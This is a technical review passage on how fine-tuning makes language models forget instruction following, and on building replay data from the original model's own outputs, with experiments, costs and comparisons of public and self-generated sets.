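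In these experiments, negative reviews directly contradict training on positive ones, but the company's staff handbook doesn't contradict the habit of using bullet points when someone asks for them. The derivation also treats all the data as one pool, in which the newest set is the smallest and has the least weight. In practice, the model trains on the newest data last and by itself, and fits it closely.

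*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this theory, helps connect it to ordinary documents. It argues that examples are most likely to trigger a return when their targets differ most from the aligned model's own predictions. That would fit the greater harm from news passages that contradict known facts. Still, the size of the pretraining set is a better explanation of why alignment is fragile than of how a damaged model ends up behaving.

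### Forgetting that retraining reverses

A model that behaves more like its base version might still retain what it learned in post-training. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that this is common. They distinguish a model's underlying knowledge from its task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a given kind of request. Spurious forgetting is a loss of task alignment that looks like a loss of knowledge.

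To tell them apart, they needed a model whose knowledge they controlled completely. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and trained a new model from scratch in three steps:

1. The model read statements about 100,000 of these people.
2. It learned to answer questions about the same people. This was the old task, and it added a way of answering but no new facts.
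3. It learned to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never seen. This was the new task, and it required new facts.

Accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of the new task's 62,500 training steps. The model is unlikely to have lost hundreds of thousands of facts that quickly. To check, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout the new task, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so the retraining could not have supplied the answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% even at the end of the new task, so the facts had remained almost intact in the weights.

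The weight changes fit this account. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as learning the old task had, which suggests that these steps undid that learning. Later steps changed them in almost perpendicular directions, most clearly in the layers nearest the input.

This led to the remedy of freezing those bottom layers during new training, which requires no old data. Freezing raised the final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44% without lowering accuracy on the new one, though replaying 20% of the old data did better, at 77%. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on the *TRACE* tasks, freezing three layers raised the average final score from 47.4% to 53.2%. But when the same model had to learn new facts, freezing three layers from the start lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%. For cases like this, such as a company teaching its model the contents of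 handbooks, Zheng and colleagues advise freezing only one or two layers, and only after the first new task.

### How much data a repair would need

The recovery experiment shows that a repair doesn't have to repeat every fact, because retraining on one set of questions can restore access to the answers to another. The retraining took only one pass, but it used half of the old question set, which covered 100,000 people, so the experiment doesn't show that a small sample would be enough.

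Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, gives a much lower figure of 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes. Wang's explanation is that fine-tuning mainly shapes the first three to five tokens of a response. If new training disturbs those tokens, the rest of the response goes wrong too, but only those tokens need repair. This could happen with the employee's request for bullet points, since a reply that opens with "The" is likely to continue as a paragraph. But Wang's measurements come from classification datasets, where a few tokens are nearly the whole answer. A request for fewer than fifty words or a consistent JSON layout constrains the entire response.

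The best recent evidence for a small repair concerns mathematical reasoning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to math problems, using a LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to the fixed original weights. One version trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another trained on 4,480 solutions once each. Both versions then solved about 95% of the test problems.

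Sheikh next trained the same adapters on everyday instructions unrelated to math. After one pass at the original learning rate, the version with repeated solutions had fallen to 86.0%, while the other still scored 94.8%. After twenty updates at three times that rate, the scores were 59.3% and 94.7%. Appending the word "Wait" when the damaged model stopped reasoning early recovered less than half of the difference, whereas five updates of reasoning training recovered 98% of it.

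A second repair is more relevant to missing alignment data. Sheikh trained the damaged model on responses to ordinary chat prompts, which showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates closed the gap just as well. The repair data only had to show the model how to approach an answer, not cover the subject in which it had failed, so an outsider can produce such data without knowing what was in the original set.

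Preventing the damage also took little data. When the model's original solutions made up 6.25% of each batch, the model lost almost no accuracy in a gentle round of instruction training. In the harsher round, it kept 91.5% accuracy, compared with 59.3% without those solutions.

These results apply to a skill that the base model already had. Sheikh also taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it could hardly do before, and the harsher training wiped out that skill however the model had learned it. Instruction following probably involves both kinds of skill. Qwen3-8B's base version passes 62% of IFEval, so a small repair might revive much of what the released version lost. Llama's base version scores under 16%. A particular developer's tone, or its judgement about when to ask a question, may have no counterpart in pretraining.

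A small repair could plausibly restore broad instruction following, but this is unproven. A direct test would follow the same logic as the test with invented people. One would train an assistant on documents until it followed instructions less well, retrain it on a few hundred instructions that include only some types of constraint, and check whether it follows the omitted types again. Zheng and colleagues, Wang, and Sheikh each tested recovery on narrower tasks. Their closest result to assistant behavior concerns safety, where ten examples of refusals restored the refusals that Llama 2 had lost after training on ten hostile examples. But refusing is a single kind of response, and an assistant has to handle thousands of combinations of format, length, tone and content.

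### Equal at release, unequal later

Sheikh's two versions were indistinguishable until someone trained them further. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found a similar hidden difference that goes back to pretraining. They trained models of 135 million and one billion parameters in three stages: pretraining on web text, post-training on a smaller specialized set, and fine-tuning on different data. In some runs, they also mixed part of the post-training set into the web text. One post-training set contained texts about music, and the other was FLAN, a public collection of instructions. Of the four combinations, the two that used FLAN resemble instruction tuning.

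In the most controlled comparison, which used the music texts, post-training continued until it stopped helping. The models then had almost the same loss on the post-training data, whether or not their pretraining had included it. After fine-tuning on chemistry texts, the models exposed to that data during pretraining had forgotten less, and more exposure meant less forgetting.

Those models had also seen more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a fixed budget of one pass through that text. Mixing some of it into pretraining now left less for post-training, which made the models slightly worse at first. Early exposure still helped them retain more after fine-tuning, and they retained the most when the text was split between the two stages.

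Their explanation uses a much simpler network with two linear layers. Suppose that the network's use of one feature is the product $ab$ of a weight from each layer, and that the ideal value is $s$. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - s)^2$ and learning rate $\eta$, one step of training changes the weights by

$$\Delta a = \eta\,(s - ab)\,b, \qquad \Delta b = \eta\,(s - ab)\,a.$$

If a feature's two weights are both zero, training changes neither, however useful the feature would be. A feature useful only for post-training data stays at zero throughout ordinary pretraining, so post-training can't develop it and has to change features that general text also uses. Later fine-tuning uses those shared features too, and overwrites them. Mixing in some post-training data early allows the dedicated feature to start developing. Fine-tuning on unrelated text then never activates that feature, so it doesn't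 change it.

Real networks are more complicated than this. The experiments were also limited to models that are tiny by current standards, and they measured only loss, because models this small score close to chance on most tasks. A lower loss on FLAN doesn't guarantee that a model will still write three bullet points when asked.

Even if the effect holds at full scale, only a model's developer can produce it, because outsiders can't choose the pretraining data. Some open-weight models may already benefit, since developers increasingly include alignment data in earlier training phases, but their scores at release won't show it. A company choosing between two models could check by fine-tuning a copy of each on a sample of its documents and comparing how far their IFEval scores fall.

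## Getting a model to write its own replay data

The company can still download the original Qwen3-8B and use it to generate the responses its own model would have given before the damage. Replay also needs a set of prompts broad enough to stand in for the ones Alibaba used. Techniques for making replay data differ mainly in how they obtain those prompts.

### Pseudo-rehearsal and generative replay

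In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed an early version of this idea, called pseudo-rehearsal, for small neural networks whose training examples were no longer available. The method feeds random inputs to the trained network, records its outputs and mixes these input-output pairs into later training. The pairs contain none of the original data, but they record how the network responds to inputs, so training on them helps preserve those responses.

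Random inputs work poorly for language models because a random string of tokens looks nothing like an employee's request, and the model's response to it reveals little about how it would respond to a real one. Generative replay, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses realistic inputs. They trained a second network to generate examples like those of earlier tasks and used the old model to label them. A language model doesn't need the second network because it already generates text.

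### New prompts from a few examples

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, worked with models that learn several tasks in sequence. Before each new task, they made replay data for the earlier ones in three steps:

1. They joined two examples of an old task, each a prompt with its answer, and let the base model continue the text. It followed the pattern and wrote another prompt and answer. Reordering the examples and sampling again produced more.
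2. They replaced the base model's answer with one from the latest model, the one about to be trained again.
3. They grouped the results into 20 clusters by similarity and kept those nearest the cluster centers, to get a varied set without the oddest items.

One of Huang and colleagues' tasks was to label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. In an invented example, a base model that has just read two labeled reviews might write "The lamp flickers and the switch came loose" and label it positive. The latest model, which has learned the task, would correct the label to negative. Huang and colleagues used the base model to write the reviews and initial labels because fine-tuning on specific tasks tends to weaken a model's ability to continue a pattern from examples.

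The evaluation used five tasks with 2,000 training examples each and scored answers by how much wording they shared with a reference answer. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model finished with an average score of 32.3 without replay and 52.6 with 200 synthetic examples per earlier task. Replaying a random tenth of the real examples gave 50.5. Training on all five tasks at once, which serves as a ceiling, gave 52.8.

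The Alpaca experiment is closer to the problem of missing alignment data, because it tests whether a model keeps its general instruction following while it learns the five tasks. Alpaca's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval fell from 21.1% to 8.8% without replay, but only to 19.7% with self-synthesized replay. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of general user requests judged by a language model. The replay set contained about 520 examples in the style of Alpaca's instruction data, along with those for the earlier tasks. Replay preserved general knowledge less well, as the MMLU score fell from 41.0% to 34.1% without it and to 37.1% with it.

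The method's weakness for an outsider is that it needs seed examples. Huang and colleagues took about 52 from Alpaca's training set, which is public, unlike Alibaba's. But they found that the seeds don't have to come from the original data. On the five tasks, examples the model had never trained on worked about as well, and so did seeds without answers. An older Llama could also write the prompts as well as the original base model. Clustering the examples mattered little, and random selection sometimes did better.

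The company could write its own seeds, but it would have to decide which kinds of request to include. Seeds about summaries and bullet points produce more summaries and bullet points, so they don't help with an ability that nobody at the company thought of until the model had lost it.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Pseudo-Rehearsal for Catastrophic Forgetting with Task Similarity in LLMs*, object that self-synthesized samples often match the real tasks poorly and that the outputs are unstable. Their method, SERS, generates inputs and labels separately. It creates inputs by combining templates with semantic masking, which is roughly like blanking out the words that carry the content. In an invented example, "The ___ stopped ___ after two ___" becomes "The kettle stopped heating after two months". For the labels, SERS blends the fine-tuned model's output with the base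 model's predictions, which is meant to keep the labels from becoming too specialized.

SERS also penalizes changes to the model, with a strength that depends on how similar the old and new tasks are. It measures that similarity with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The full method reduced forgetting by over two points compared with strong earlier methods of the same kind, but this figure doesn't isolate the benefit of separating inputs from labels. Someone protecting an assistant would presumably want the original instruction-tuned model to supply the steadying predictions, because a pretrained model's predictions would pull the assistant back towards its behavior before post-training.

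### Leaving the user's turn blank

A chat template puts one marker before the user's message and others after it to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the model only the first marker. The most natural continuation is a user's message, so the model writes one and stops. *Magpie* then adds the remaining markers, and the same model writes the reply.

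This method needs no seeds or task description. One message that Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote this way is "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?" Others are more elaborate, such as a word problem about a water tank that drains by a different fraction each day. Some are odd. One is a long story about a cup of coffee that is lighter near the surface than at the bottom, with a question about whether the assistant has ever noticed this. Another is a detailed description of a personnel manager's salary data, with no question.

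Xu and colleagues generated three million conversations with the 8B version of Llama 3 and one million with the 70B version, then trained base models on samples of them. They also applied the technique to Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Others have since used it for replay. Ding and Wang drew 100,000 prompts from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In *Talking to Yourself*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models write conversations to mix into the models' own fine-tuning data.

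The company can steer the output with a system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Xu and colleagues got math prompts by telling the model that it was a math assistant whose users would ask about a wide range of problems. A similar message about staff who want short answers in fixed formats should produce more of the requests that the damaged assistant fails. The company shouldn't use this as its only source of prompts, because when Xu and colleagues added a general-purpose system message, the prompts became easier and their overall quality dropped.

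Chat-template prompting doesn't work through an ordinary chat API, which adds the markers itself and requires a message between them. A bait prompt works through any chat interface because it asks for questions in an ordinary message. Sun and colleagues asked Llama 2 "Give me some questions about everyday life" and then fed the questions back as prompts. The bait also narrows the subject, so a request for everyday questions is unlikely to produce requests for JSON.

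### Why a chat model may be bad at writing user turns

Sun and colleagues resorted to the bait prompt because they found Magpie "not fully compatible" with the Llama 2 models. There is a general reason to expect such trouble. Supervised fine-tuning usually multiplies each token's loss by a mask that leaves only the assistant's tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{assistant's tokens} \\ 0 & \text{everything else} \end{cases}$$

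Suppose a training conversation begins with the user message "List the notice periods in three bullets". Training teaches the model to predict the reply, but the words of the message have $m_t = 0$, so training never corrects the model's predictions of what a user would type. The loss would be the same whether the model gave "List" a probability of one in a million or one in ten after the user marker.

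Training a model only on replies still changes the probabilities it assigns after the user marker, because the same weights predict both sides of the conversation. This change is only a side effect and might not be helpful, since the model could start writing a reply where the user's message should be.

Marek and colleagues think that masking may leave instruction-tuned models unable to write user prompts reliably. Xu and colleagues report good prompts even from models whose developers masked the prompts in training. They hypothesize that the models retain an implicit memory of the instructions they were trained on, but leave this for future research. Pretraining may also help, since web text contains many questions written by people. A practical way to check whether a particular model writes good prompts is to sample a few hundred from it and read them.

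### Starting from nothing at all

Marek and colleagues avoided the problem by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text and letting it continue, instead of asking it for a user's message. Pretraining documents start with this token, and the model wrote similar text. The first three samples were the title of a randomized controlled trial, an essay beginning "The classic tale of Cinderella has its roots in a medieval", and the opening lines of a Python program.

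Loss masking, which makes a chat model's user turns unreliable, may also partly explain why the model still starts web pages or programs when sampled from the start token alone. This is surprising because conversations in Llama 3's format also begin with that token, followed by a chat marker. But if the mask covers the marker, as it covers everything outside the assistant's replies, fine-tuning never teaches the model to predict it there. The model could then keep doing what it did before fine-tuning.

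The technique requires the model's weights, but it doesn't require prompts, a chat template or a model that is good at following examples, so it works even with tiny models. It can fail when a model has learned from several distinct collections of text. Marek and colleagues gave each collection its own start token in their experiments with small models, because a shared token doesn't indicate which kind of text should follow. Some tokenizers, including Qwen's, have no start-of-text token, so with those the company would have to try the marker that separates documents.

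The bigger limitation for the company is that samples like these represent pretraining text, not conversation. When Marek and colleagues trained the Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, a KL penalty on start-token samples almost completely prevented forgetting. But they measured forgetting on three multiple-choice benchmarks of science and general knowledge. An essay on Cinderella does not train the model to keep a reply under fifty words, and it is an open question whether such samples would protect that ability.

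### Public prompts, fresh answers

A company that doesn't trust a model to invent user prompts can take real ones from a public set of conversations. It downloads the set, deletes the answers and has the original model write new ones. WildChat, for example, contains 652,000 conversations between people and OpenAI's models. Suppose one prompt asks for an explanation of tides for a ten-year-old, and GPT-4 answered in two paragraphs. The replay set would keep the prompt but replace that answer with the short bulleted list that the original Qwen3-8B writes.

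Replacing good answers with those of a smaller model makes sense here because the aim is to preserve the smaller model's behavior. Training Qwen3-8B on GPT-4's paragraphs would change it further by teaching it to write like GPT-4. Huang and colleagues tested the substitution on their five tasks by having the latest model write new answers to the real prompts from earlier tasks. Replaying the prompts with these answers worked better than replaying them with the real ones. Replaying synthetic prompts with synthetic answers usually gave results between the two. The training loss also fell more slowly on real examples, which fits their explanation that a model needs less adjustment to learn from its own answers.

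This method also has the fewest requirements. The original model only has to answer questions, so this is the main option for API customers. The quality of the replay set depends on the prompts. The company's own logs may be the best source of these if staff used the assistant before the extra training, because their requests are the kind it now has to handle.

### Sampling and filtering for a different purpose

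Most published settings come from work on building good training data for a base model. Replay data should instead represent how the original model behaves, including its unremarkable behavior, and some common settings make the data less representative.

Sampling is one of them. Temperature is a setting that sharpens the next-token probabilities when it is below 1. Top-p sampling keeps only the likeliest tokens, enough of them to reach a total probability of $p$. Sun and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a $p$ of 0.9 by default. Xu and colleagues wrote their prompts at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.25 for variety, but for the replies they used greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. Marek and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities as they are. Applied to the invented example of a reply's first token, these settings would produce replay data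 with the following proportions:

| Setting | "-" (opens a bullet) | "The" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only the first row matches the original model. With the next-token loss, the other two train the model towards a narrower version of itself. That may be harmless, or even welcome if the rare openings were bad, but it doesn't preserve the original behaviour. The KL form of the replay loss reduces the problem because its target doesn't depend on the sampled token, but it still covers only the sampled contexts.

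Filters can do more harm. Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rate each prompt for quality and difficulty, removed near-duplicates by comparing numerical representations of the text, and scored the replies with a reward model. Their filter for the 8B model's data keeps prompts of at least good quality and medium difficulty, requires the reply to score higher than one from the base model, and then keeps the 300,000 longest replies. A correct answer in three short bullets would therefore be among the first removed. They also suggest setting a minimum reward score to remove repetitions and refusals. Repetitions should be removed, but a company that filters out refusals loses the only examples that could preserve the model's refusal behavior.

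For replay, then, it makes sense to delete only duplicates, broken text and replies cut off by the length limit. Sun and colleagues used no filter at all.

### Conversations, tools and hidden reasoning

Single questions and answers leave out much of what an assistant does. Employees follow up with "now make it shorter", and the model has to use the earlier turn to interpret "it". Xu and colleagues get a second turn by appending the user marker again after the first reply, so that the model writes the user's follow-up. The 8B model sometimes failed to write as the user, so they added a system message describing a conversation with several rounds.

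Public conversations are of limited use here because once the original model has written a new answer to the first message, the person's second message may refer to something that was only in the old answer. The company can keep only the first exchange, or have the model write the later user turns as well.

Tool use adds text that neither the user nor the assistant writes. If an employee asks when a contractor is free, the assistant writes a calendar query in a fixed format, a program returns the result, and the assistant uses it to reply. To generate such an example, the company would describe the available tools in the system message, let the model write the user's request and the assistant's query, run the query on a real or simulated calendar, and insert the result before sampling continues. If the model kept writing without that result, it would make up the calendar entries, and training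 on them would teach it to invent results. The company also has to choose the tools without knowing which ones Alibaba trained with. Starting from a bare user marker is unlikely to produce tool requests, because nothing in the context mentions a tool.

Replay data for a reasoning model needs to include the reasoning and the markers around it, since bare answers would train the model to skip the reasoning. In its thinking mode, Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before the answer. Someone running the weights sees all of it, but an API may return only the answer. Qwen3-8B can also answer without thinking, so the set needs both kinds of reply. The samples also need a high enough length limit. Sun and colleagues capped theirs at 256 tokens by default, and many reasoning traces would hit that limit long before the answer. In Sheikh's experiment, reasoned replies to everyday questions restored mathematical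 ability, which suggests that the prompts may matter less than the format.

### What 100,000 samples cost

Xu and colleagues recorded the length of their samples and the time they took on NVIDIA A100 processors, from which one can work out the cost of a set of 100,000:

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per sample | 426 | 478 |
| Tokens in 100,000 samples | 42.6 million | 47.8 million |
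| Processor hours | about 7 | about 61 |
| Cost at 2024 cloud prices | $12 | $110 |

For the 8B model's three million samples, four processors took an hour and a half to write the prompts and 50 hours to answer them. A company therefore saves almost no time by having its model answer public prompts instead of writing its own.

Strict filtering raises the cost of generation. If the filter keeps one sample in ten, 100,000 finished samples require a million raw ones, or 426 million tokens from the 8B model. Generating those tokens still costs only about $120, plus the cost of scoring the samples. Two-turn conversations averaged 611 tokens per turn for the 8B model, so 100,000 of them come to 122 million tokens. If a reasoning trace averages 4,000 tokens, which is a guess, 100,000 samples with traces take over 400 million tokens.

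Ding and Wang's pipeline is the most elaborate. For each of their 100,000 prompts, three models (Llama-3-70B-Instruct and two others, such as GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) wrote three answers each. All three models then graded all nine answers, and the pipeline kept the one with the highest average score. If the answers are as long as the 70B model's samples and the prompts are about 50 tokens, the models together write about 385 million tokens of answers and read about 1.3 billion tokens to grade them. GPT-4 does a third of that work, at API prices.

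The full pipeline made little difference. After fine-tuning on medical data with the pipeline's replay set, Llama averaged 39.21 on four benchmarks, compared with 39.00 for the original model and 38.81 with a replay set that used a single unfiltered answer from Llama itself. Including answers from other models also makes the replay set a less faithful record of the original model's behavior.

Replay sets can be much smaller than 100,000 samples. Sun and colleagues mixed 10,000 task examples with 10,000 conversations written by the model itself. At their default limit, those conversations total at most a few million generated tokens. Training on the mixture takes more compute than generating the conversations, since they double the number of examples and the model goes through all of them three times. For a model of Qwen3-8B's size, the company could generate several candidate sets for less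 than the cost of an afternoon of an engineer's time and test which one protects its assistant best.

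## Public, self-generated and borrowed replay data compared

The company can get replay answers by downloading public conversations as they are, having the original Qwen3-8B write its own, or borrowing the data that another developer made for a different model. The published comparisons mostly favor the original model's own answers, even though public answers often come from stronger models. The margins are often small, and in one experiment the training loss mattered more than the source of the text.

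### Eight public sets and a reconstructed one

Ding and Wang ran the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a mix of 17% private medical questions and answers and 83% general instruction data. The general data came from a public set in eight runs. In the ninth, it came from the 100,000 prompts that Llama had generated, with answers that three models had generated and judged. The training sets were all the same size, which implies about 20,000 medical examples in each. Each run made one pass through the data at a low learning rate and updated all the weights.

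The four tests were MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), IFEval and the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems:

| General data | MATH | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.34 | 80.99 | 46.74 | 4.92 | 39.00 |
| GenQA | 15.41 | 80.43 | 43.33 | 4.48 | 35.91 |
| OpenHermes 1 | 15.52 | 81.91 | 45.31 | 4.21 | 36.74 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 15.62 | 82.33 | 45.63 | 4.79 | 37.09 |
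| Tulu V2 Mix | 16.62 | 82.69 | 46.47 | 4.19 | 37.49 |
| UltraChat | 20.31 | 81.57 | 45.15 | 4.08 | 37.78 |
| ShareGPT | 20.24 | 81.31 | 46.14 | 4.31 | 38.00 |
| WildChat | 22.11 | 81.32 | 45.83 | 4.12 | 38.35 |
| Evol-Instruct | 22.30 | 82.52 | 45.76 | 4.64 | 38.81 |
| Reconstructed set | 23.29 | 81.93 | 46.73 | 4.88 | 39.21 |

Every public set lowered the average, while the reconstructed set raised it slightly. Ding and Wang take this as support for their warning about poorly matched replay sets.

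Most of the difference comes from mathematics, where four of the public sets lowered the model's score by 6.7 to 7.9 points. On IFEval, seven of the eight public sets left the model above its original score, and three also left it above the score it reached with the reconstructed set. Without the MATH column, Tulu V2 Mix averages 44.45 and the reconstructed set 44.51. The table therefore gives good reason to worry about mathematics, but little reason to think that public data would fail to preserve bullet points and word limits.

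Ding and Wang attribute the losses in mathematics to public sets often containing too much everyday conversation and too little complex reasoning. WildChat doesn't fit this explanation well, because it consists of ordinary people's conversations with a chatbot yet preserved mathematics better than six of the other public sets. Another possibility, which nobody has tested on these sets, is that some include worked problems in a style unlike Llama's, and that training on them disrupts how Llama solves problems.

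The study also lacks a run on the medical data alone, so readers cannot tell how much damage the replay data prevented. GenQA made up 83% of the training examples in the GenQA run and may itself have caused much of the loss. A run on GenQA without the medical questions would have shown whether it did.

Neither results table includes a medical score, although the abstract says performance on the new task improved. Without that score, a replay set could look good because it kept the model from learning much medicine. The company needs to know both how well its assistant follows instructions and how well it answers questions about the handbooks.

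The smaller gaps in the average are also hard to interpret, because IFEval's sampling error alone can move the average by about 0.4 points. That equals the gap between the reconstructed set and Evol-Instruct, and is twice the gap between the reconstructed set and the original model. The large drops in mathematics are well beyond what chance would explain. All the results come from one model at one mixing ratio.

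Stronger models may also account for some of the reconstructed set's advantage. Ding and Wang describe using GPT-4's answers as a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. With Llama's single unfiltered answers, the average was 38.81, the same as with Evol-Instruct, the best public set. This simplest form of self-generated replay did slightly better than Evol-Instruct in mathematics and slightly worse on IFEval.

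The reconstructed set also differs from the public sets in both its prompts and its answers, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Ding and Wang credit the prompts, which they could have tested by having Llama write new answers to the WildChat or UltraChat prompts. Other experiments provide some evidence that the answers also matter. Huang and colleagues got better results from real prompts when they replaced the reference answers with the model's own, and Qwen3-8B's own answers preserved its chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did.

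### The same text with a different loss

Marek and colleagues also compared sources of replay data, but they varied the loss as well. In their smallest experiment, which used a two-million-parameter model, the self-generated samples looked exactly like the original training data. This match was easy to achieve because every example was a short string of digits.

A more realistic test used a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. The original pretraining data was available, so it could be compared directly with samples from the model. With a KL penalty, real and self-generated text both gave the least forgetting. Next-token loss on replay text did only slightly worse. LoRA, often recommended as a gentler method, learned less mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

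Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language. Because Meta's pretraining text is private, they replayed either Llama's own samples or text from the pretraining data of OLMo 3, another developer's model. With the KL penalty, both sources almost completely prevented forgetting. With the next-token loss, the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than no replay.

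The same text could help or harm because the two losses pull the model towards different targets. Let $P$ be the original model's distribution over the next token, $Q$ that of the model in training, and $R$ the distribution that the replay text follows. The average next-token loss on the replay text is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}[-\log Q(x)] = H(R) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\|\, Q).$$

$H(R)$ is the entropy of the replay text, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Training can't change it, so minimizing this loss brings $Q$ closer to $R$, the source of the text. If the text was sampled from the original model's full distribution, $R$ equals $P$, and the two losses have the same target. If the text comes from OLMo 3's corpus, the loss trains Llama to predict that corpus. The KL penalty on the same text still compares $Q$ with $P$, because the text supplies only the contexts and the target probabilities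 come from the frozen copy.

The effect on a single training step is easy to calculate. A model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. For token $i$, one step of training moves the score in proportion to

$$\text{next-token loss: } R(i) - Q(i) \qquad\qquad \text{KL penalty: } P(i) - Q(i).$$

The left-hand expression is an average over many pieces of replay text. The model in training starts out identical to the original, so $Q = P$ at the first step, and the KL penalty has no effect until the new material changes the model. The next-token loss on borrowed text, however, changes the model from the first step.

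In the earlier example, the original model opened its reply with "-" half the time, with "The" 40% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time. Suppose that borrowed text continues the same context with those tokens 5%, 90% and 5% of the time. The first step would then move the scores in these proportions:

| Replay signal | "-" | "The" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, any text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
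| Next-token loss, own samples, on average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token loss, own samples, when the sample is "Sure" | −0.50 | −0.40 | +0.90 |
| Next-token loss, borrowed text, on average | −0.45 | +0.50 | −0.05 |

On borrowed text, the next-token loss makes bullets less likely before the company's handbooks have had any effect. On the model's own samples, the effects of this loss average out to zero, but each sampled token still shifts the model. The shift from "Sure" cancels only when other samples from the same context produce "-" and "The" in the right proportions. Marek and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between the two losses on self-generated text to this sampling noise, which is worse in small batches.

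They suggest that the pull towards a new distribution may explain the Verilog result, but they did not test this separately. This explanation fits their experiment with the 205-million-parameter model, where training with the next-token loss on real replay text did little harm. That model had already been trained on the same text, so $R$ and $P$ were already close.

It may also explain part of Ding and Wang's table. They trained mostly on public answers, using the ordinary supervised loss. If other writers solve problems differently from Llama, the loss would have pulled Llama towards their methods. A KL penalty on the same conversations might have preserved Llama's mathematical ability, but they didn't test one.

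A practical way for the company to use public text is to keep a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-8B, run it on the public conversations during training, and penalize differences between its predictions and those of the model being trained. This requires an extra pass through the frozen model for each piece of replay text. The penalty also has a gap in coverage, because in a conversation that GPT-4 wrote, it preserves Qwen3-8B's predictions for continuing GPT-4's partial answers, which may differ from those Qwen3-8B would write itself.

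The amount of replay text can be small. In their small-model experiments, Marek and colleagues' default replay batch was a quarter the size of the new-data batch. Replay also let models with six million parameters train at a high learning rate without the forgetting this usually causes, so they learned the new material sooner.

These experiments do not directly show that replay protects an assistant, because the Verilog study tested knowledge rather than instruction following, and both of its replay sources resembled pretraining documents. It was also the only experiment on a model with at least a billion parameters. Most of the others used models with at most 46 million.

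### Jupiter-N and Forget-Me-Not

Developers have also used replay in full-scale projects, where they want a good model more than a clean comparison. Locai Labs, a British company, first applied its method, Forget-Me-Not, to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct, whose alignment data is private. Tech.eu's *Locai Labs launches the UK’s first foundational LLM to rival GPT-5* (2025) describes the resulting model, Locai L1-Large, as "never forgetting what it has learned".

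Locai Labs had the model write training examples and grade them for qualities such as correctness, relevance and conciseness. The company mixed these with translations into Welsh and other less widely supported languages, material on British culture, and questions about the model's identity. *Locai L1-Large* reports an IFEval score of 92.45%, compared with 91.97% for the original model, and changes of no more than a point in mathematics and science scores. That is a good result for a model whose original data was unavailable, but Locai Labs did no matching run without the self-generated examples, and it trained only a LoRA adapter, so the model might have forgotten little even without them.

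Its successor, Jupiter-N, starts from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. Locai Labs' *Jupiter N 120B* gives April 2026 as the release date. Drayson wanted to add Welsh, British cultural knowledge and greater skill at command-line work, and could use both real and self-generated replay data:

| Part of the mixture | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line sessions | 30,000 | 595.9 million |
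| Welsh legislation, parliamentary proceedings and chat | 57,500 | 45.7 million |
| British culture and the model's identity | 3,410 | 1.6 million |
| NVIDIA's original instruction-following conversations | 15,000 | 52.0 million |
| Nemotron's new answers to UltraChat prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 million |
| Nemotron's reasoning traces | 2,060 | 3.3 million |

The last three rows are the replay data and make up 22% of the examples. Drayson calls all of it on-policy, but uses the term loosely, because the unmodified Nemotron wrote its answers before training began and 15,000 of the examples come from NVIDIA's dataset. Replay is just under 10% of the mixture's tokens. Its share of the tokens actually used in training could be larger, because the command-line sessions average about 20,000 tokens and the training sequences were 2,048 tokens long.

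The old and new data are also hard to separate, because the 20,000 Welsh chat examples are machine translations of NVIDIA's own instruction-following data. Training on them may have reinforced the original behavior in another language.

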